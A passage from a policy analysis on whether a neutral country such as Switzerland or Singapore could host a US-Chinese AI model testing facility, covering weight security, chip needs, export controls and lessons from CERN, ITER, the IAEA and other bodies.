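Singapore has fewer international organisations than Geneva, so spies have fewer diplomatic posts to hide in. Its assertive security service can detain people without trial. In 2017 Singapore expelled Huang Jing, a Chinese-born American professor, accusing him of being an agent of influence for a foreign country it did not name. It also detained Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean who had pleaded guilty in the United States to working for Chinese intelligence, when he came home after serving his prison sentence there.

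Singapore's record on computer security is less reassuring. In 2018 attackers stole the personal data of 1.5 million patients, including the prime minister, from the health group SingHealth. An inquiry found that staff had missed chances to stop them. In July 2025 the government disclosed that the group UNC3886 was attacking the country's critical infrastructure. Security researchers link the group to China, which denied involvement, and Singapore again did not publicly blame any country.

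That discretion helps Singapore stay on good terms with everyone, but it would be less welcome at a testing facility, where the victim of a theft would want to know who did it. China also has reason to doubt Singapore's neutrality, since Australian newspapers reported in 2013, citing Snowden's documents, that Singapore had helped Western agencies tap undersea cables.

### What would a thief get?

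The model's weights would be the most valuable thing to steal. A government that stole them would have a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to train, and it could remove the safeguards with fairly little extra work. The owner could never make the weights secret again. They would lose value as newer models came out, but a facility that kept receiving the newest models would always hold something worth stealing.

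Leaked test questions would spoil future tests, and those about biological weapons could give a criminal ideas. Records of successful tests might be worse, because they would contain the model's dangerous answers and show how the evaluators had obtained them. A spy could use even a list of scores to identify which model was best at cyberattacks and therefore most worth stealing.

Nevo, Lahav and colleagues provide a useful scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the American research institute RAND. It has five levels, each for a stronger attacker:

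| Security level | Attacker it should probably stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, a few weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A routine operation by a leading state agency | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

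RAND thought no one could reach level 5 in 2024, and expected that doing so would require help from government security agencies. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protection for its weights, but said its claims did not cover sophisticated state attackers. That would put its security at around level 3. Companies have presumably improved since then, but none appears to have shown publicly that it could withstand a major state's best effort.

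A facility for American and Chinese models would need level 5, because the two most capable attackers in the world would each want the other's models. The Swiss intelligence service has only a few hundred staff for all its work, so it probably couldn't defeat an operation by either country, even with good guards and a good law.

A neutral site arguably adds little danger if it is at least as secure as the company that made the model, because a thief will go for the weakest copy. The site could even be more secure. A company has to let thousands of employees and millions of customers use its systems, while a testing facility could keep its machines offline and admit a few dozen people. But another copy still gives a thief another chance, and a company already worried about security at its own site is unlikely to welcome a second one.

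### Leaving the weights at home

The simplest way to protect the weights is for the developer to keep the model on its own computers while evaluators in Geneva send it questions over a secure connection, much as customers do. Government institutes already do much of their testing this way. A thief who broke into the Geneva office could steal the questions and answers but not the model.

Remote access has three main weaknesses. The developer can see the questions, so evaluators need new ones for the next round. Evaluators also can't be certain that the model answering is the one the developer plans to release. A rival who collects enough answers can use them to train its own model, so the developer would want to limit how many questions the evaluators ask.

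Evaluators may also need more than a model's answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only query a model will miss problems they could find by examining its internal workings or retraining it. Developers could provide some of this access remotely, through tools that report on the model's internal activity without releasing its weights, but detailed reports would reveal more about how the model works.

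Evaluators could instead travel to the developer and work on an isolated computer there. This allows deeper testing and leaves nothing valuable in the neutral country, but it puts the evaluators back in a rival's country, where the local security service could search their luggage for the test questions. Washington is also unlikely to let Chinese evaluators into a leading American laboratory. It might accept Swiss or Singaporean evaluators, but China would have to trust them too.

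Special hardware could in principle protect both sides' secrets. The model and the questions enter a sealed part of a chip in encrypted form, and only the results come out. OpenMined, a non-profit, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute, using GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as a stand-in. The method is promising, but researchers with physical access to such chips have repeatedly found ways past their protections. China would also have to trust the American companies that make the best of these chips, which would be difficult after Crypto AG.

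Whatever its design, the office should keep as little data as possible. It could publish only whether a model crossed an agreed threshold and delete the prompts and answers after a few weeks, but then nobody could recheck a disputed result. One compromise is to keep the records encrypted so that opening them requires a key from each rival, though either rival could then block a review by refusing to use its key.

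A neutral capital could probably protect an office of this kind well enough, since most of what stayed there would be methods, schedules and verdicts. The institution should bring weights to a neutral site only for tests it can't run any other way, and start with older models whose theft would matter less. It should bring them for one test at a time, on machines both rivals have checked, and destroy the storage devices in front of both rivals before anyone leaves.

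## Can a neutral state obtain and keep the chips that AI testing needs?

Evaluators who bring a model's weights to a neutral site need chips there to run it. The best AI chips are American designs, mostly Nvidia's, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. No likely neutral host makes a substitute, so the site would depend on chips whose sale the United States can control. How much this matters depends partly on how many chips the site needs.

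### Testing is much cheaper than training

A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes. If each chip has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, the weights alone need 11 chips. The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, so 16 chips is a more practical figure for one copy.

Suppose evaluators give the model 1,000 tasks, such as breaking into a mock computer network, and let it try each one ten times. If it writes a million tokens (word fragments) per attempt, it will write 10 billion in total. One copy of the model on 16 chips might write 2,000 tokens a second across many tasks at once. At that rate, the tests would take 58 days. Ten copies on 160 chips would finish in six days.

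Evaluators may also want to retrain the model to see how easily a thief could remove its safeguards. Full retraining takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 16,000 gigabytes. That requires 167 chips, or about 200 when working memory is included. To test an American and a Chinese model in the same week and retrain one of them, the facility would need about 520 chips.

Training such a model from scratch is far beyond a facility of this size. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token of training text, so 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, 520 chips would take about 18 years. A site with 200,000 chips, about as many as xAI had in Memphis in 2025, would take less than three weeks.

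Developers don't publish the size of their best closed models, which may well be larger than this. A five-trillion-parameter model would raise the testing programme's needs to around 2,600 chips. If developers keep the weights on their own systems and evaluators test remotely, the neutral office needs hardly any chips.

### What the candidate hosts already have

Switzerland could run this programme on Alps, a supercomputer it already owns in Lugano. Alps has more than 10,000 Nvidia processors, each with 96 gigabytes of fast memory, so the programme would use about 5% of them. Swiss researchers used Alps to train Apertus, an open language model with 70 billion parameters. But many scientists share the machine, and the operators of a facility that holds secret model weights would want their own chips in separate, locked rooms.

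Singapore's national supercomputing centre has a machine with about 320 of Nvidia's H100 chips, enough for a smaller programme. Commercial data centres there have many more, but land and electricity are scarce.

The Gulf states have far greater ambitions. In November 2025 the United States allowed G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each. G42 had earlier agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems to satisfy Washington. A country whose companies get chips by cutting ties with China may struggle to persuade Beijing to leave a model there for testing.

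### How American law follows a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls. It can require a licence when a company ships a chip out of the United States and again when someone moves it between foreign countries. Under the "foreign direct product rule", it can also control goods made abroad with American technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools or software, so a Swiss buyer can't avoid the controls by ordering directly from Taiwan.

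American controls also depend on who will use the chip. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any organisation with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it operates. Later changes left doubt about whether this rule still applied, but new guidance in May 2026 confirmed that it did, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026).

US chip export rules did not stop companies from renting computing power. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion in which BIS held that its rules did not cover cloud computing. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore legally use them in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore.

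### Two rules in two years

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. According to the Swiss retailer Digitec, only 18 countries could import them without restrictions, and Switzerland was not one of them. Neither was Austria. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists Singapore in the same middle tier. Large buyers in that tier needed an individual licence or approval under a special programme for data centres, and each country had a cap.

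Neutrality does not explain which countries were in the top tier, which included Ireland, a member of no military alliance, but not Poland, a NATO member. The rule also let buyers in the middle tier order up to roughly 1,700 advanced chips without a licence, so it would have been little obstacle to a testing facility of the size worked out above.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The replacement took 18 months.

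The US Bureau of Industry and Security's interim final rule on remote access to GPUs came into force on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the changes. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or whose owners are based there. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has an American headquarters or parent. It restores older licence requirements for a group of countries that includes the Gulf states.

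| Possible host | January 2025 rule | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, Austria | Middle tier | No general licence requirement, but limits on Chinese buyers and users |
| Singapore | Middle tier | Licence needed unless the buyer is American-owned |
| UAE, Qatar | Middle tier | Licence needed |

Switzerland and Singapore had the same status in January 2025, and now Switzerland has a clear advantage. But the rules have changed too quickly for that advantage to justify choosing a site for the next twenty years.

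The new rule also removed the control that BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had placed on the weights of advanced closed models. This helps a neutral facility, because an American developer would need one fewer licence to take a model to Geneva.

BIS (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed its release. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has kept chips out of the AI talks with China, but talks about a testing facility would almost certainly have to cover them.

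### Would an international body need a licence?

The May guidance from BIS (2026) covers "entities" with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China. A body based in Geneva and jointly run by several governments has neither, even if China is a member, so it could probably buy chips for use in Switzerland without a licence. The World AI Cooperation Organization would lack this legal advantage if it settles in Shanghai as planned, because even a branch in Geneva would belong to an entity with a Chinese headquarters.

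Employing Chinese staff should not change this, since the rule depends on where an organisation is based. Using evaluators lent by a Chinese state laboratory might change it, because BIS could argue that the laboratory was the real user. American law can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export to that person's country. Running a model on a chip reveals little about how to make the chip, but the facility would want a written opinion before it let a Chinese engineer repair one.

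The models are a bigger problem than the staff. The November rule covers computing power provided "to or for" Chinese companies, and that might cover running a Chinese company's model to test it. The facility could argue that it works for its members and that the company gets only a report. But if the company learned from the tests how to improve its model, it would have benefited from American chips.

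The facility might be small enough that the question doesn't arise. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The Chinese half of the programme above would be under the threshold, at 160 chips, or 360 with retraining. With a five-trillion-parameter model, it would need about 1,800 chips, well over the threshold.

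Morrison Foerster points out that the rule also applies if the chips' use later changes, even if the current owner had no part in the original sale. A facility that bought chips to test American models could therefore need a licence when it began to test Chinese ones on a larger scale. The threshold counts linked data centres together, so the facility could not avoid it by splitting the work between Geneva and Vienna over a shared network.

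Washington can't easily remove chips that are already running in Switzerland, but it can stop Nvidia from supplying replacements, spare parts and software updates. The facility could keep working for a while, though within a few years the newest models might be too large for its machines.

If BIS did require a licence, it could base the conditions on the terms it set in January 2026 for selling certain advanced chips to China. Those terms require buyers to screen remote users and an independent laboratory to check each shipment before it leaves the United States (Federal Register, 2026). A testing facility could meet such terms far more easily than a commercial cloud company, because it would know every user by name.

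### Chinese controls on chips and models

China could offer its own chips for testing Chinese models. Testers would then not need Nvidia's chips, but American law could still be an obstacle. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break US export rules, since Huawei had probably made them with American technology. A Swiss technician who installed the chips or an American evaluator who used them could be taking a legal risk.

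The Chinese government has its own suspicions about American hardware. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied building any back doors.

Chinese law also restricts exports of some AI technology, including, since 2020, the kind of recommendation algorithm that TikTok uses. The government could use such controls to stop a developer from sending a closed model to Geneva. It has less control over models whose weights Chinese companies have already published, because the facility can download them, but those are also the models for which the facility least needs to be secure and neutral.

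### RISC-V moves to Switzerland

The foundation that maintained RISC-V, an open standard for designing processors, has already moved from the United States to Switzerland because of fears about American trade controls. RISC-V is a published set of basic instructions that any company can build a chip around without paying a fee. The foundation had more than 325 members, including Qualcomm, Alibaba and Huawei, when some foreign members began to worry about US trade curbs, according to Reuters' *US-based chip-tech group moving to Switzerland over trade curb fears*.

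In March 2020 the organisation became a Swiss association, RISC-V International. It said at the time that the United States had placed no export restrictions on the standard, and that the move reduced uncertainty without circumventing any existing rule. CSIS's *Sustaining Standards Leadership* reports that membership grew from 236 in 2019 to more than 4,600 in 2025, with the board split among Americans, Chinese and Europeans. The move may have helped, though a free standard that saves companies licence fees would probably have grown anyway.

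American politicians remained interested in RISC-V. In 2023 members of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned that it could help China get round US controls. Bunnie Studios' *Regarding Proposed US Restrictions on RISC-V*, a blog post by a hardware engineer, describes a request by 18 lawmakers from both parties to limit Americans' work with the standard. The engineer opposed the limits, arguing that they would mostly reduce American participation.

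CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that the move had severely limited what the US government could do. BIS could not stop a Swiss association from publishing a standard or admitting Chinese companies. Its only clear option was to restrict the American members, which might have given the Chinese members more influence.

The move therefore protected the organisation but not its American members. The US government appears not to have restricted those members so far, perhaps because it would have gained little by doing so.

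Being based in Switzerland would protect an AI testing facility much less than it protects RISC-V International, which produces documents that anyone can read once they are published. The facility would need a steady supply of American hardware and the cooperation of American developers, and the US government could cut off both without doing anything in Switzerland. The facility would share RISC-V's one political advantage, which is that an American withdrawal would leave the Chinese with more influence.

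### The hosts have restrictions too

Switzerland has become warier of Chinese researchers. ETH Zurich, the federal university whose supercomputing centre runs Alps, now screens applicants from countries such as China, Russia and Iran, and applicants in sensitive fields, including AI. By autumn 2025 it had reviewed about 1,250 applications and rejected more than 80, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss universities seek to stem tech espionage after Iranian scandal*. EPFL, its sister university in Lausanne, rejected 48 that year. The scandal in the title involved a former EPFL researcher whom Italy arrested at the request of the United States over navigation technology for Iranian drones.

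These numbers are small, and they don't show how many of the rejected applicants were Chinese. According to Swissinfo, ETH Zurich's rector, Günther Dissertori, told a newspaper that the decisions depend on risk and that a person's origin only triggers a closer look. A Chinese evaluator who has worked on AI and cyberattacks at a state laboratory might be rejected after that closer look.

The rules may also tighten. *Knowledge Security in Switzerland* (Sudan, 2025), a report for the country's universities, found gaps in Swiss law on security screening of individuals. The working group behind it, led by Dissertori, wants better rules and national coordination. Under its proposals, a candidate rejected by one university could not get in through another.

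An international organisation with its own immunities could hire whom it liked, but only if it didn't use university buildings or machines. If it rented time on Alps, its Chinese staff might have to pass ETH Zurich's checks. Swiss export law could also affect the people it worked with. EPFL's *Export Control* warns its researchers that even an informal discussion, email or presentation may count as an export and need permission. A Swiss professor who advised the facility on testing for cyber weapons might have to ask the government before sending notes to a colleague in Beijing.

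In Singapore the restrictions have more to do with hardware. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) describes charges against four companies over servers that probably contained controlled American chips. Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025, executives of one group told the suppliers Dell, Super Micro and Asus that the group's own companies would use the servers. The servers then went to Malaysia. In November 2026 a fifth person appeared in court, facing 41 charges (Tan, 2026, *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*). The charges concern 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026).

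Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so the prosecutors charged the defendants with deceiving the suppliers. If a facility there promised Nvidia that only its own staff would use the chips and then let a Chinese developer's engineers run them, it could violate Singaporean law as well as American law.

The government also wants to keep Washington's trust. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong responded to the November rule by offering to help with American checks on how companies in Singapore use their chips (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). BIS had already inspected one data centre company, Megaspeed, in June 2025. Data centres will have to check whether their clients have Chinese owners, and the rule favours American cloud companies over local ones (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*).

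This policy makes sense for a country that needs American chips, but China may not want to leave its models where American inspectors are welcome. An American cloud company could supply the facility's chips without a licence, but that would probably make China even less comfortable.

### Could a treaty exempt the facility?

If the United States and China wanted the facility, they could largely solve these problems by exempting it from their own rules. American export regulations already have an exception for equipment sent to the IAEA for official inspections, and another for the chemical weapons inspectors in The Hague. These exceptions don't appear to cover the most advanced AI chips, but BIS could write a similar one that does.

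The IAEA also owns a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, opened in 2019 for countries whose normal supply fails. Russia and China agreed to let the fuel cross their territory, so an international body can own sensitive material in a third country with the consent of rival powers. The comparison makes the AI case look somewhat easier than it is, because low-enriched uranium is an ordinary commercial product that keeps for decades. AI chips need replacing every few years, so the exemption would have to cover the next generation of chips as well as the first.

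Space cooperation is a less encouraging precedent. The 1998 agreement on the International Space Station requires partners to share the goods and technical data the project needs, but only if their national laws allow it. Export controls therefore stayed in place, and American engineers needed permission to discuss some matters with Russian partners. An American law passed in 2000 also restricted payments to Russia for the station. Congress relaxed it in 2005, when NASA needed seats on Russian spacecraft, and then had to renew the exception several times.

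China was never a partner in the station, but in the 1990s it launched American commercial satellites under special agreements. American guards watched over the satellites in China to protect their technology. After a Chinese rocket crashed in 1996, engineers from an American company helped investigate the failure without the necessary licence. Congress responded in 1998 by putting satellites under much stricter controls, and the launches soon stopped. The guards had protected the hardware, but the engineers' advice ended the arrangement. Evaluators who explain to a Chinese developer why its model failed a test could cause a similar scandal.

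An exemption therefore needs to be narrow enough to withstand a hostile hearing in Congress. It could name the facility, cap the number of chips, cover replacements and repairs, and state exactly what evaluators may tell a developer. BIS could grant it most quickly by regulation, but a later administration could withdraw it just as quickly. A treaty approved by the Senate would be harder to undo, though a later act of Congress could still override it in American courts. China would have to make matching promises about its own chips and models.

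The members could also buy spare chips at the start and agree that either must give notice, for example two years, before withdrawing the exemption. That would give the facility time to finish its tests and return or destroy its hardware, but no treaty can make the US government sell it later chips.

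## Does the host's neutrality matter more than membership and decision rules?

The host's neutrality probably matters less than who belongs to an organisation, what they contribute and how they make decisions, judging by events since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. CERN, the physics laboratory on the Swiss-French border, ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024. But Russia is still a full member of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in the south of France, although France belongs to NATO and arms Ukraine.

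### CERN ends one agreement and keeps another

Russia was an observer at CERN but never a member. Its institutes took part under a five-year agreement that renewed automatically unless one side gave notice at least six months before it expired. About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN before the invasion, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024).

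The CERN Council, which is made up of the member states, cut these ties in stages. In March 2022 it suspended Russia's observer status, ruled out new collaborations and condemned Russian institutes that had publicly supported the invasion. In June it said it intended to end the agreement when it expired. In CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022), the Council recalled that the laboratory was meant to bring nations together after the Second World War, but argued that aggression "runs against the values for which the Organization stands". It did not mention Swiss neutrality. The Council made the decision final in December 2023 (CERN, 2023).

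CERN could afford this. Physics Today reports that it had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running experiments, plus equipment worth 50 million francs for upgrades. About 90 scientists were able to stay because they found jobs with institutes in Europe or the United States. The accelerators kept running well, so CERN passed two of the three tests of resilience, but it failed to keep rivals together, which was the third.

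The Council treated the nuclear research institute at Dubna differently. The institute has 16 member countries and its own agreement with CERN, but Russia provides nearly 80% of its budget and 93% of its staff. In 2022, CERN's companion resolution on Dubna noted the institute's close ties to the Russian government, and Vladimir Putin visited it on 13 June 2024. About a week after the visit, the Council decided not to end the agreement, as CERN's director-general reported (Gianotti (2024), in *News from the June 2024 CERN Council Session*).

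Ending it required a two-thirds majority. Many countries abstained and only Hungary clearly opposed the exclusion, according to Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia*. The agreement renewed itself by default, so governments that didn't want to take a position helped to preserve it. (The default for OSCE field missions was the opposite.)

CERN preserved only a modest relationship with Dubna. Its spokesperson called the relationship symbolic, and Dubna can't start new joint projects with CERN. But the Council made opposite decisions about two Russian partners during the same war and at the same site, so the location can't explain the difference.

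### ITER has no way to expel a member

ITER's seven members are China, the European Union (through its atomic energy body, Euratom), India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Their treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), has no procedure for expelling a member. Under Article 26, any member except the host can leave once the treaty has been in force for ten years, but a member that leaves still owes its share of the construction cost. Adding an expulsion clause would require every member to ratify it, so Russia could block one.

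Western governments evidently accept that ITER cannot expel a member. A White House spokesperson said in 2022 that there was "no provision for expulsion", according to the science policy writer Mitch Ambrose. In 2025 the EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, told members of the European Parliament that a country could leave only by its own choice, according to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*.

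Under Article 6, the members must agree unanimously on the total budget, the director-general and any new member. For most other decisions, including the annual budget, they seek consensus and, if that fails, vote, with votes weighted by contribution. A single member therefore can't hold up the annual budget the way Russia did at the OSCE.

Members of the France-based fusion project contribute mostly by making parts. Russia's 9.1% share includes equipment that protects the reactor's superconducting magnets. A 200-tonne magnet coil was able to leave St Petersburg by ship for France in late 2022 because the project is technically exempt from sanctions (Research Professional News' *France-based fusion project is technically exempt from sanctions over the war*).

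In December 2026 Alain Bécoulet, one of ITER's deputy heads, said that the project could not develop without Russia, according to Век's *Россия обеспечивает более 9% стоимости реактора ИТЭР и поставляет уникальные компоненты* (2026). He was speaking at a conference in St Petersburg and may have been polite to his hosts, but a magnet of the size Russia supplies would be hard to replace. A Russian scientist quoted by TASS made the same point when contrasting ITER with CERN, and added that the treaty protects Russia from exclusion.

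ITER has also taken on new work with Russia. In June 2026 it signed a cooperation agreement with the Kurchatov Institute, a Russian nuclear research centre, and the next month it received Russia's science minister, according to ITER's *Member visit* (2026). In European Pravda's *Why Russia still cooperates with Europeans in the nuclear sector* (2026), Ukrainian energy analyst Olena Lapenko objects that ITER has become an exception to sanctions and that Russia has strengthened its role as a supplier of critical parts.

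SpaceWar reports that Pietro Barabaschi, who runs ITER, has acknowledged that keeping Russia in the project has caused administrative problems and difficulty shipping components. The European Parliament's *Discharge 2024* notes that the first plasma has slipped from 2025 to 2035 and completion to 2059. Most of the delay is unrelated to the war, though dividing the manufacturing among seven members makes every mistake harder to fix.

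These dates also create a political problem. The treaty lasts 35 years, until 2042, and the members can extend it by at most ten years, to 2052, if they decide unanimously by 2036. If completion takes until 2059, they will have to amend the treaty, and Russia will have to ratify the amendment.

Russia was a founding member of ITER but took part in CERN without being a member, and its contribution to ITER is much harder to replace. Two cases are too few to show how much each difference mattered. But ITER shows that a rival can stay in a shared facility in a NATO country, even while that country is arming the rival's opponent in a war.

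An AI testing facility would be harder to share than ITER. ITER's members license the inventions they make for the project to one another for public fusion research, whereas AI developers would bring secrets they don't want copied. The ITER treaty also leaves national export controls in place, which would be a serious problem for a body that depended on American chips.

### Voting in Vienna and The Hague

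The IAEA in Vienna and the OPCW, the chemical weapons body in The Hague, have fared rather similarly since 2022, although of the two host states only Austria is neutral. In both organizations, the other members can outvote Russia, and Russia has remained a member.

The IAEA's 35-seat Board of Governors takes most decisions by simple majority. On 3 March 2022 it voted 26 to 2, with Russia and China against, to deplore the invasion of Ukraine and call on Russia to stop its actions at Ukrainian nuclear sites. Later resolutions demanded that Russia leave the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. Russia stayed, but it has let the agency keep a small team of experts there since September 2022. The team reports on shelling, power cuts and the state of the reactors, and nobody else could do this credibly for both sides.

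The IAEA's statute allows members to suspend a country that persistently violates its terms, but not to expel that country. When a journalist in Kyiv asked the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, why Russia was still a member, he replied that this did not depend on him (Interfax-Ukraine's *Depriving Russia of status of member state of IAEA*).

Voting also has limits. In June 2025 the IAEA's Board found by 19 votes to 3 that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and after the war Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. The Board could reach a finding over Iran's objections, but the IAEA's inspectors still needed Iran to let them in.

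OPCW members try to reach consensus on matters of substance, but can decide by a two-thirds majority if they fail. In November 2023 Russia failed to win re-election to the Executive Council for the first time since the OPCW began work in 1997, though it remained a member of the organisation. A year later, OPCW experts confirmed that samples from the front line in Ukraine contained CS, a riot-control gas that the Chemical Weapons Convention bans in warfare. By then, inspectors had also verified the destruction of the last declared American chemical weapons.

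Russia has reasons to stay in a body that votes against it, because membership gives it information, a chance to argue its case and a say over inspections elsewhere. The location of the headquarters seems to add little to these reasons, though the two organisations also share features that make them sturdier than most, including large memberships, technical staff and binding treaties.

### One country blocks the rest

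The Wassenaar Arrangement has its secretariat in Vienna. Its 42 members, which include Russia, Ukraine and the United States but not China, agree on lists of weapons and sensitive technology, and each country then controls exports of the listed items under its own laws. Changing the lists requires consensus, and Russia has blocked many proposed updates since 2022.

The old export control lists still work, but they matter less as technology advances. In September 2024 the United States introduced its own controls on quantum computers and some advanced chipmaking equipment, and waived licence requirements for exports to countries with matching rules. Several allies had already adopted similar controls. Work on export controls therefore continued in a looser group without Russia. This arrangement suits the countries in the group, but it leaves a rival out of the discussion.

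In Geneva, the United States stopped the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body from hearing appeals in trade disputes. The body had seven judges, appointed by consensus among the members, and three judges heard each appeal. American governments complained for years that the judges exceeded their powers, and from 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment. By December 2019 too few judges remained to hear a new appeal, and the Biden administration did not lift the block. A country that loses a case can now stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing, because the body has no judges to hear the appeal.

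Some lawyers argued that WTO members could have appointed judges using a more general voting rule in the organization's treaty. The members never tried it, probably because they feared that the United States would leave. A voting rule is of little use if members won't use it for fear of how the outvoted side will react.

In 2020 the EU, China and others set up a substitute for the WTO's Appellate Body among themselves, under the WTO's arbitration rules. It has heard several disputes, including a patent case between the EU and China decided in July 2025. This keeps two large trading rivals under common rules, but the United States has not joined.

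### Eight organisations compared

Like the OSCE, the Arctic Council works by consensus, but its secretariat is in Tromsø, in NATO member Norway. In March 2022 the Council's seven other members stopped meeting with Russia. They later resumed some technical work, mostly online.

| Body and seat | Decision rule | Are the rivals still in? | Does it still decide? | Does the work continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
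| CERN, Swiss-French border | Votes | No; Russia was only an observer | Yes | Yes, without most Russian institutes |
| ITER, France (NATO) | Unanimity on the largest questions, otherwise weighted votes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but very late |
| IAEA, Vienna (neutral) | Votes | Yes | Yes | Yes, where countries admit inspectors |
| OPCW, The Hague (NATO) | Votes if consensus fails | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wassenaar, Vienna (neutral) | Consensus | Yes | Few new controls | Partly; new controls have moved elsewhere |
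| WTO Appellate Body, Geneva (neutral) | Consensus on appointments | Yes | No appointments | No |
| OSCE, Vienna (neutral) | Consensus | Yes | Some, often after long delays | Partly |
| Arctic Council, Tromsø (NATO) | Consensus | Yes | Some | Partly |

Seven of the eight organisations kept their rival members, so membership is a poor guide to which ones function well. As the next two columns show, the organisations that can vote on ordinary business kept functioning and those that depend on consensus ran into trouble, whether the host country was neutral or in NATO.

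This doesn't prove that voting rules save organisations, because governments tend to insist on consensus where they trust each other least and have the most to lose. A consensus rule may therefore partly be a symptom of the mistrust that later causes the deadlock. The appointment rule of the WTO's Appellate Body, however, caused little trouble for most of the body's first two decades. The rule did not create the American complaint, but it allowed the United States to shut down the whole body on its own.

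The comparison also makes voting look more useful than it would be in a US-Chinese AI body. The IAEA and the OPCW decide many things that Russia can ignore, but a US-Chinese body would need the outvoted country's cooperation on almost every important question. Voting would help it most with work that can continue without that country's active help.

### Departures that no host could prevent

On 7 January 2026 Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations and other bodies, saying they no longer served American interests. They included the UN's population and women's agencies in New York, the climate convention's secretariat in Bonn and the International Trade Centre in Geneva. They also included an anti-piracy arrangement based in Singapore and the renewable energy agency in Abu Dhabi. The US exit from the World Health Organization, which Trump had ordered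 a year earlier, took effect later that month.

These bodies sit in neutral Switzerland, non-aligned Singapore, a NATO country, a Gulf state and the United States itself, so the host's status was evidently not the deciding factor. Washington also treated organisations in the same city differently. In Geneva, it left the International Trade Centre but stayed in the International Telecommunication Union, which helps set technical standards and allocate radio frequencies. It also stayed in the IAEA in Vienna. Washington seems to have based its decisions on whether it wanted each organisation's work, which a host can do very little to change.

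A treaty can at least make leaving slower and more expensive. An AI facility could fairly easily adopt ITER's rule that a departing member still owes its share of construction costs, which would add to the cost of leaving chips behind. But a government determined to leave might accept losing a few hundred million dollars, which is small compared with what its companies spend on AI.

### What the large studies measure

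Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, followed 561 organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, of which 218 (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015. Deaths were much more common during wars and other geopolitical upheavals. Organisations with global membership survived better than regional ones, and those with broad tasks did better than those with narrow ones.

Technical and scientific organisations were less likely than average to die, while security organisations were more likely to. An AI testing body could fit either category, because its daily work would be technical but governments would treat its subject as a matter of national security. The study counts only organisations with at least three member states, so it would exclude a body whose only members were the United States and China.

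Some organisations stop functioning without anyone officially dissolving them. In another article, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni recounts how this happened to the international commissions for the Elbe, the Oder and the Danube. They never met again after Germany withdrew from them and a fourth river commission in November 1936.

Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, took a stratified random sample of 150 organisations from 1815 to 2014. They distinguished outright death from replacement by a successor and from absorption into another organisation. Secretariat size was the only significant predictor of death, and organisations with larger staffs were more likely to survive. They suggest that staff can defend their organisation, but acknowledge that powerful countries may instead give large staffs to organisations they already intend to keep.

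The study found no benefit from flexible design, such as clauses that make a treaty easier to amend or leave. Its theory also counts majority voting as a kind of flexibility, because it prevents gridlock. But the study measures only whether an organisation exists, so this finding doesn't necessarily contradict the pattern in the table. A gridlocked organisation still exists, and the OSCE would count as a survivor in every year since 2022.

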